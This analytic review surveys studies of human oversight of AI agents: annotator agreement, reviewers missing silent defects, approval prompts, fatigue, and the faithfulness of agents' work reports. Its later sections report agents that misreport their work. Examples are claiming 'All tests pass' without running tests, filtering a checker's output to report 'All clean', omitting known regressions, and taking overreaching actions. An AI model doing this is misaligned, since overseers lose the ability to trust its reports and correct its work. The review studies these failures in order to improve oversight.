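*Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, too many for people to label from scratch, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a first set of labels with supporting evidence. Two people then read each failed run, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. These included when the decisive error occurred, when recovery stopped being possible in practice, and when the first visible sign appeared. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion.

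This is far above the agreement in LongRCA Bench for a similar causal question. Part of the difference may be real, because the failed runs averaged 42 steps and half of the decisive errors fell within the first seven, so the annotators had less to search. A draft that cites specific steps can also help a reader find evidence they would otherwise miss.

Annotators who start from a draft may anchor on it, staying too close to the first answer they see. Two annotators who read the same draft are no longer independent, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose they would agree on 40% of runs without a draft. If both keep the draft's answer on half of the runs and agree at the old rate on the rest, their measured agreement rises to 70%. Their κ would rise in the same way whether the draft was right or wrong.

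ATBench offers some evidence that people are more lenient when they check an existing label than when they choose one themselves. During the audit, reviewers changed the failure mode for about 13% of the unsafe runs (67 runs). The three students who later chose labels themselves differed from the corrected labels in 33% of cases. For the type of harm, the reviewers changed 7% of labels and the students differed on 15%. The gap was small for the source of the risk, where the reviewers changed 13% and the students differed on 15%.

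Anchoring is only one possible explanation. The auditors were members of the research team and may have known the categories better. Their task was also easier because they only had to decide whether the trajectory supported the existing label. A trajectory can support a second-best label even if someone labeling it from scratch would choose a different one.

OSWorld-Pro's reviewers initially read the annotator's finished work and commented on it. They were good at pointing out particular flaws but struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. The team then had them label each run themselves first, and the software highlighted where the two sets of labels differed. This takes roughly twice the labour, but it measures agreement between people who haven't seen each other's answers. Annotators were not allowed to use language models.

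Qi and colleagues checked for anchoring in TrajErrBench, where annotators saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the coding runs, the final label matched these models' suggestions in 55.8%, 31.4% and 48.8% of cases, respectively. The researchers take the variation as a sign that no single model determined the result. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. All three annotators saw the same short list of candidate steps, which makes agreement more likely even if they chose each model's suggestion only some of the time.

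In the paper, GPT-5.4 matched 55.8% of the final labels when it wrote suggestions for the annotators, but only about 10% when it was later tested as a judge of the trajectories. When writing suggestions, it was told which tests had failed, which must have helped. The annotators also read its answer before choosing their own, which may have raised agreement. The data can't separate these two effects, but having some annotators label a random sample without suggestions would.

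A draft label can also come from comparing the agent's run with known correct values, which is firmer evidence than a model's opinion. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built computer tasks, executed a correct workflow for each, and recorded the right value at each stage. When an agent failed, their software compared its run with these values to locate the root cause, and people then verified the result for the test set. Experts also repaired unrelated mistakes before that point, so each history contained exactly one root cause.

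This removes much of what LongRCA annotators had to infer. With a recorded correct price, they would have no reason to argue about whether a hotel rate covered one night or two. Such a record is especially useful because the errors in CUA-Recovery stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. However, the method only works for tasks with a known correct course, and the repaired histories are tidier than the runs the agents produced.

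### How often one annotator finds the right step

Agreement alone gives a rough idea of how accurate the LongRCA annotators were. The following estimate is not from the paper. Assume that every run has one true root-cause step and that each annotator finds it with probability q. Assume also that their errors are independent and that two people who both miss it never choose the same wrong step. They then agree only when both are right, so

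q² = 0.403, which gives q ≈ 0.63.

Each annotator would be right about 63% of the time.

Relaxing the assumptions mostly lowers this estimate. If two annotators who both missed the right step chose the same wrong one a quarter of the time, the estimated accuracy q would be about 60%. Runs also differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, every annotator finds the step in 40% of runs and none finds it in the rest, which gives the same agreement with an average accuracy of only 40%. Average accuracy can be at most about 70%, because at least one annotator is wrong in each of the 59.7% of pairs that disagree.

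The estimate could be too pessimistic because it assumes that only one step is correct. In the travel example, a reader who chose step 74 over step 73 would count as wrong, though both notes contain the same misreading and only the one at step 74 fed into the final plan. Some researchers prefer to allow for this, and Zhang and colleagues mention a dataset, MP-Bench, that accepts several plausible failure-inducing steps for one run.

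The final labels may well be more than 63% accurate, because two experts reviewed the disagreements. Their task was simpler than the annotators' because they could compare two or three proposed steps, each with a written argument, against the original records, rather than search a long log for one step. Under the same assumptions, both annotators are right in 40% of runs, exactly one is right in 46%, and neither is right in 13%. The final labels would be 87% accurate if the experts always recognized the correct proposal, and 77% accurate if they recognized it in 80% of the disputes that contained one. Accuracy could be higher still if the experts also found the true step in some runs where both annotators had missed it.

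Adjudication can also go wrong. An expert may prefer the better-written rationale, and annotators who settle a dispute by discussion may defer to the more confident person. Neither problem is visible in the finished dataset, which records only one label per run. Agreement figures are therefore informative only if they are measured before disputes are settled, as in LongRCA Bench.

Most LongRCA labels never went through this process, because 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotator. That choice is defensible. If two people had read each run, the same 1,343 readings would have covered only about 670 runs, and a larger set makes it easier to compare judges across different kinds of task. But when a single annotator makes a mistake, there is no second label to reveal it. The agreement measured on the other 294 runs applies to these 747 only if the two groups are similar.

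The team re-examined every run at the end, including those with one label. It removed 60 of the 1,200 reviewed runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The number of wrong labels this caught is unknown. The ATBench audit suggests that people who check an existing label sometimes accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Zhang and colleagues caution that their agreement figures don't measure the accuracy of the final labels.

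They tested whether the choice of annotator would change the ranking of the automatic methods. For the 294 runs with several labels, they replaced the final label with a randomly chosen annotator's label, and repeated this 10,000 times. The leading method stayed first on exact matches every time, so comparisons between methods seem fairly robust to who labelled the runs. The scores themselves are less reliable, because wrong labels still limit how high a method can score.

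## Experiments on human reviewers: missed defects, time and fatigue

People who use agents decide for themselves how much to check, whereas dataset annotators are paid to read whole runs and follow set rules. Users may also never find out what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what users miss by planting errors. They had 36 people use a coding agent on short Python tasks. When the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases.

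### Defects that pass the tests

Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In every round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the supplied tests, and one with a blatant defect that failed them and had a comment pointing to the problem. The code had to pass the tests before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

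In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The study separates three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the code, and effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. The 71 silent-defect tasks ended as follows.

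| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did more than the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, so doing only the minimum explains few of the misses. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested anything specific to the task.

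Their confidence barely predicted whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Self-rated thoroughness was more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

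Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Those who found a defect also had to correct the code and test it again, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. Average time on a task is also a poor predictor of how often participants fixed its defect. The task with the refund defect took 6.1 minutes on average, and participants fixed the defect in 75% of cases. Another task, in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, took an average of 8.7 minutes, but only one of 12 people fixed the defect.

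Eye tracking didn't provide a reliable marker of success either. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect had fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) per minute. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another had more fixations per minute on the one they fixed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't differ reliably between fixed and missed defects. The clearest difference in the interaction logs was that participants went without typing for 62% of the time on defects they fixed and 43% on those they missed. They may have been reading or thinking, but there is no way to confirm this from the logs.

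Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than the rest.

The overall rate of 39% is specific to these six defects and would have been quite different with six others. It may be too high for ordinary work, because two thirds of the agent's functions were faulty and one participant began to suspect traps. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and put in less effort, which may have lowered the rate. Nobody had to read a long trajectory. The result applies most directly to runs like the refund example at the start of this report, where a plausible check passes and the reviewer must think of a different one.

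### Whether warnings and approval prompts help

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before but recognized the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Feedback, practice and suspicion of further traps could each explain the improvement, and the design can't separate them.

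A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off quickly, but caution that the second group contained only six people. Another reason for doubt is that participants who hadn't yet seen a blatant defect in that round fixed 39% of silent ones. If the effect simply wore off, the rate should return to about that level, not fall to 9%.

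In other experiments, people supervise an agent while it acts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how user and agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but users' success in stopping such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they could tell that a particular moment called for their judgment, and that having the controls to intervene wasn't enough.

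When software asks people directly to approve actions, they also approve some they should stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised 18 actions in a simulated day, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had a model review the actions for them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence, such as spending money.

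The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. This was because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

These numbers imply that the 140 rules came from 35 people, at four rules each, who faced 245 overreach actions in total. They therefore blocked about 40%, so the group that reviewed every action blocked about 60%. If too many prompts were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. The comparison is only a weak test of this, because setting rules in advance may have changed how people read the later prompts. The prompts also described one action at a time, so participants didn't have to find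 the problem in a long record.

### How people check agents at work

Interviews help explain why people rely on tests and general checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards, they used shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan instead of reviewing the code in full, assuming that the agent had followed the plan.
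- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, explanations and change summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library themselves.

One developer said of the agent's intermediate work, "I don't care what it does in between." Another read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Corrections add to the reading, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since there is more material than anyone can read. That seems fair for the small tasks these developers delegated, which they could still manage to review afterward. The silent-defect experiment suggests what reviewers can miss when they rely on passing tests, and the risk is greater in long agent runs, where more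 can go wrong that the tests don't cover. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, so habits may differ elsewhere.

One developer ran the same prompt on two agents and trusted the answer more if the two agents agreed. As with panels of model judges, this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write one script that copies data between Excel files. The engineers examined the request and the agent's plan carefully. As output filled the screen during execution, two of them looked away, and a third made the remark in the paper's title. At the end, they mostly checked whether the right file had appeared. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarize the first function.

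The engineers had decisions to make during planning and little to do during execution, so what is sometimes described as engagement declining over time may partly reflect the change in work. They might have looked away just as quickly if execution had come first. Not knowing how many functions a spreadsheet contains is also weak evidence of poor oversight, since a reviewer can verify the spreadsheet without counting them.

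Better tools don't necessarily close the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface for finding errors raised confidence more than accuracy.

### What a careful reading costs

The time per item varies enormously between studies, mainly because the questions differ.

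| Study | Task for the reader | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Obtain and check one short function with a silent defect | 6 to 11 minutes |
| LongRCA Bench | Find the step that caused a failure | 30 to 40 minutes per run |
| OSWorld-Pro | Give every step four labels | 5 to 20 hours per task |

LongRCA Bench runs have a median of 145 steps, so its annotators had about 12 to 17 seconds per step. They can't have examined every step closely in that time, but they had summaries to guide them and could skip whatever seemed irrelevant to the failure. OSWorld-Pro's annotators couldn't skip steps, because they had to compare screens and decide whether each action advanced a subgoal. A later reviewer labelled the run again. If all of OSWorld-Pro's 5 to 20 hours went into a single run of 55 steps, each step took between 5 and 22 minutes.

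Reviewers can spend less time per run because they were asked a narrower question, could navigate the run more easily, or read it less carefully. To distinguish these causes, researchers also have to measure what reviewers miss.

Even with the quicker kind of reading, the 1,343 readings in LongRCA Bench's main round would have taken about 670 to 900 hours, or 30 to 41 hours for each of the 22 annotators. At that pace, a developer with 1,000 new runs a day would need more than 60 full-time reviewers to read them all. With so many hours of similar work, it also matters whether people read later runs as carefully as earlier ones.

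### Whether reviewers tire

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people miss more faults the longer they spend reading agent trajectories. The closest data, on trajectories and agent-written code, show improvement in later rounds. Participants in the silent-defect study did better in the second round, and LongRCA Bench annotators agreed more often in the main round than during calibration. People in both studies had gained practice or guidance by then, which could have hidden any effect of fatigue.

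*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that checking a model's work is tiring. Sixty people did three Python tasks with and without AI assistance. An index of verification load combined signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between activities. Assistance reduced workload and improved correctness overall, but verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue across tasks. The study measured how tired people felt, which does not establish that tired reviewers miss more faults.

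*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), by contrast, found that AI assistance increased workload when people had to understand existing code. The increase was similar for short and long code and for experienced and inexperienced readers. The paper attributes it to readers having to check the assistant's statements as well as understand the code. The two studies' results may differ because an assistant can save people the work of writing code, a saving they don't get when they only have to read it. Reviewing a trajectory with a model's help is more like the reading task.

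#### Evidence from labelling tweets

The most detailed figures on how agreement declines come from much simpler material. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a training set, the annotators labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets each. Their agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of κ sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 20%, so raw agreement between pairs of annotators fell from about 94% to 68%.

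The annotators also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which can be a sign of inattentive labelling. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Shuffling the final labels at random would give an average run of about 1.6 tweets, because two labels make up most of the dataset. The increase is small, and a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could produce much of it.

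The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotators' labels for the same tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch, the average gap exceeded 20 days, as the student annotators fitted the work around the end of the semester. Speed doesn't explain the loss of agreement, because the annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had already levelled off.

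Fatigue is one possible reason for this pattern. Annotators' standards may also drift apart over several weeks, or students may pay less attention near exams. The early agreement may also have been unusually high because annotators discussed the tweets. The software hid their labels from each other, but people who label the same tweet within the same minute may be sitting in the same room.

Studies of trajectory labelling should report agreement by date and batch as well as overall, because the overall κ of 0.76 for the tweets does not show the decline. The drop is unlikely to be the same size for trajectories, since the annotators needed only about 9 to 20 seconds per tweet and had no long chain of events to follow.

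#### Evidence from watching for rare signals

Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the decline in people's ability to notice rare signals during a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed a larger share of these jumps after the first half hour.

Someone who approves an agent's actions as they happen is in a similar position, especially if the agent rarely does anything wrong. The comparison is weaker for someone who reads a finished trajectory, because a faulty step stays in the log and the reader can return to it, while the double jump is gone a moment later. The double jump is also easy to see, whereas finding a fault in a trajectory often requires connecting two steps, such as a column heading and a calculation that ignores it. Tired readers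 may be less willing to look for such connections, but we can't tell from the pointer test how soon that happens.

Some proposals for agent oversight assume that reviewers perform worse as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human approval as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tiring reviewer can reduce safety. The number of actions a reviewer can safely be sent depends on how quickly real reviewers' performance declines.

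### An experiment that would measure fatigue

To test the effect of fatigue directly, researchers would give reviewers a mix of trajectories in three-hour sessions, some without faults and some with faults at known positions. Each trajectory would appear early in the session for some reviewers and late for others, so that difficult ones weren't concentrated at one end of the session. The researchers would also vary whether the fault came early or late within the trajectory. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a tired reviewer from one who always skims the second half. Reviewers would practise beforehand and get no feedback during the session, and half of them would take regular breaks.

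Measuring how fatigue affects reviewers requires sound runs as well as faulty ones. If reviewers raise fewer flags on both as the session goes on, they may just have become more reluctant to flag anything. If they miss more faults but raise as many false alarms as before, they have become worse at telling faulty runs from sound ones. Clearer instructions might be enough to fix the first problem, while breaks or shorter shifts might help with the second.

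Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose reviewers find 60% of faults in their first hour and 45% in their third. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 173 readings of faulty runs in each of those two hours, if the readings were independent. If runs took ten minutes each and one in six were faulty, each reviewer would read one faulty run per hour, so the experiment would need 173 reviewers and about 520 hours of reading. With half-hour runs like those in LongRCA Bench, it would need about 520 reviewers and 1,560 hours. A lower share of faulty runs, which is more realistic, would increase both numbers.

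## What is lost when reviewers read a summary instead of the full record

Reading one long run carefully can take half an hour or more, so most people start with something shorter, usually the agent's self-report. Sometimes another model summarizes the trajectory, or an interface arranges parts of it into a diagram or checklist with links to the original steps.

In the refund run, the agent reported the total as verified, although the total mixed dollars and euros. Another model's summary might have mentioned the currency column. An interface could have listed "all amounts are in euros" as an assumption, with a link to the rows. All three versions leave out most of the run. A reader's chance of catching the error depends on whether the version they see includes the clue and how easily they can check the original.

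### How much of a run the agent's report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared self-reports with action logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one logged action, by file name or command where possible and otherwise with the model's help. They define omission as the share of actions that no claim matches:

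omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions)

Mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven.

Much of this follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since a claim can match only one action, a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. If an agent writes that it updated twelve test files and the model treats this as one claim, the report counts as covering only one action, although the reader has learned about twelve.

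For a second measure, recoverability, the researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, based on how often each type occurred. They describe the mean score of 0.202 as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 isn't a share of the log. If every action on the model's list were right, an F1 of 0.202 would mean the list covered only 11% of the log. A human reader might do better, because the researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, whereas a developer who reads that an agent fixed a function can assume it opened the file first.

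Neither measure shows whether the missing actions mattered. According to the paper's abstract, omission didn't depend on whether people later had to correct the agent's work, but in the paper's regression it was slightly higher, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

A summary is meant to leave out most steps, and doing so isn't in itself deceptive or harmful. Few users want to hear about every file search. In the refund run, the omission that matters is the fact that the column contained two currencies, and a report that covered half of the log could still leave it out.

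### Whether reports drift toward the plan

Many agents state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether an agent that departs from its plan later writes a report that resembles the plan more than the work. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types. Divergence is the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order. The repair index compares the report with both sequences:

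repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, skips the test, and reports all three. The whole report matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 1/3.

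Reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across 2,327 sessions the median index was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, meaning the report was closer to the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the log when agents followed their plans and were closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this result.

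Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers classified actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent searched test files through shell commands, and these searches count as "execute" even though the definition of "read" includes searching. An agent that planned a search, ran it in the shell and truthfully reported it could therefore appear to have done something else and reported the planned action instead. If such mismatches are common, they would produce some of the correlation on their own. The researchers also caution that the index measures the sequence of actions, not intent or false claims about outcomes.

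### When the report is wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, they used a model to judge whether the log supported it. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| Hand coding | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log supports the claim | 29 | 7 |
| Log doesn't support the claim | 37 | 26 |

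The model accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, and κ was only 0.185. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. The model's sensitivity and specificity on this sample add up to only 1.22, which is too low to reliably correct its overall estimate that 35.3% of claims are unsupported. The researchers draw no conclusions from that estimate, which they regard as a lower bound because the model was lenient.

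In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people label reports from the same collection. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Their published precision and recall figures imply that 484 of the 2,356 individual claims, or about 21%, were unfaithful.

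That is well below the supposed lower bound of 35%, and different definitions could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues didn't call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test, and they left out claims they could neither confirm nor refute from the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich required each claim to be supported by an action in the log.

False claims often come with real work. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that the check had run, then reported "All clean". A reader can't detect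 either problem from the agent's report, and the passing tests make the first report more convincing.

Reports that admit problems seem more trustworthy. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be around 13%, but it makes sense for a reviewer with limited time to check claims of success first. The benchmark also found a harmful omission, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions in the version it delivered but left them out of its report.

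According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. The user is then reading a summary of the subagents' own reports.

A model with access to the full trajectory can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding trajectory and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had seen. Their figures imply that the model found 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. When they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 289 and raised 78 false alarms.

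This is far better than the result on the 99 hand-coded claims, but the judge there was an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and was given only a selection of actions. The same team designed both the detector and the labelling rules, which may have raised the agreement between the detector and the labels. One false alarm shows how much such rules matter. The detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked that the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because they considered the file a normal side effect of the command.

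### Summaries by another model

If a separate model writes the summary, the agent no longer controls the account of its own work, but that model still has to choose what to keep. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) examined model-written summaries of coding runs, with separate fields for the goal, the material the agent explored, its edits and its overall path. Comparing texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, showed that the goal field was close to the original issue and the edits field was close to the submitted patch. The summaries mostly preserved differences in how the agents had worked, while differences between successful and failed runs showed up mainly in the patches.

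Such a summary may therefore describe the process well without revealing whether the result was right. The evidence for this is indirect, because embeddings can miss small differences that matter. For example, "all tests pass" and "one test fails" are similar sentences with opposite implications. A person reading the summary would notice that difference if the model had included it.

### Interfaces that guide the reader

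*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested several ways to present the work of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent uses a web browser and the user can watch or take over. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists every action and summarizes groups of them. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's text log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Even the step-by-step text can differ from what happened, so a reviewer may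 also need the screenshots.

The second study compared three types of hand-made summary of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and could open the full trace at any time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

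| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Mean time on wrong answers | Visits to the original trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 7.1 minutes | 4 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4.9 minutes | 2 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9.0 minutes | 8 |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a plausible series of steps and hides the mistakes within them. But each design had its own tasks, and only two of the three had wrong answers, so one unusually easy or difficult task could account for the whole difference between the flowchart and the specification. People also spent the most time with the specification and went back to the trace most often when using it, so the extra checking may have helped more than the list it gave them.

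For the third study, the researchers linked a specification directly to the trace and compared this interface with a version of the original one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

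| | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, although the confidence interval for that effect includes zero. They also made two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24, so the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers.

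The change in confidence may matter more. With the original interface, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have used low confidence to choose which answers to recheck. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure either way. The effect on missed errors is uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, but the checklist is a plausible cause. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. To find that error, the reader had to distrust the check mark and open the evidence.

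Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That probably raised accuracy with both interfaces and may have hidden a difference between them that would appear in everyday use, when people check less.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit, but it measured how people felt about the review. Fourteen researchers spent 20 minutes reviewing each of two research runs, which had lasted 84 minutes on average. One interface had a chat panel and a file viewer. Atlas added a tree of the agent's decisions, including options it had rejected or postponed, and several ways to arrange its outputs. Both interfaces gave access to the full transcript.

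Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for how well they could see what the agent had decided and why, compared with 3.8 for the simpler interface. Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Both transcripts included the options the agent had rejected, but people found them hard to locate in the plain one, so Suh and colleagues attribute the improvement to legibility rather than extra information. They didn't score whether participants understood the runs correctly, and the Magentic-UI results are a reason not to assume that people who feel better informed make better judgments.

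### What access to the source adds

A reader may still notice when a summary leaves something out. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often model reviewers notice such omissions. The name refers to a Google workflow in which one model session, the elephant, develops a software design with a person over a long conversation. A fresh session, the goldfish, then reviews the design document without having seen that conversation.

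Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and wrote a scripted conversation for each with the help of a model. The same model then reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
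| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document contains an error visible on its own terms | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results from how Farrag selected the conflicts, keeping only those that test reviewers had failed to spot from the document. In one example, the design has chat commands expire after five minutes, although the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The document is clear and consistent, so a reviewer who sees only the document has no reason to object.

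The omitted decisions are more informative, because Farrag didn't filter them in this way. Some leave a gap that a careful reader may ask about, such as when a design requires event logging but doesn't mention how to keep the tests from writing to disk. Others leave no trace in the document, and the document-only reviewer missed 43 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three readings.

Reading the document more times didn't make up for the missing conversation. Together, the three document-only reviews found 98 of the 141 omitted decisions, or 70%. Google's five-stage review, which was also limited to the document, found 54% and took five times as long as a single review.

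Design reviewers who don't see the conversation lose the record of what the developer wanted, which they could have compared with the design. Reviewers who don't see the full trajectory also lose the record of what the agent did and what happened as a result. The two cases are most alike when a summary leaves out an instruction. For example, a reader who doesn't know that refunds.csv had to stay unchanged has no reason to object when an agent reports that it "updated the file".

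Access to the full record probably helps less with long trajectories. Most of the conversations had only about 1,800 to 2,400 words, and each decision appeared once in plain language. With conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions in 15 documents. But a trajectory can be much longer, with the evidence split between a tool result and a line of code. Models scored whether each review had found the defect. They performed well on test cases with known answers, but Farrag didn't compare their scores with independent human labels.

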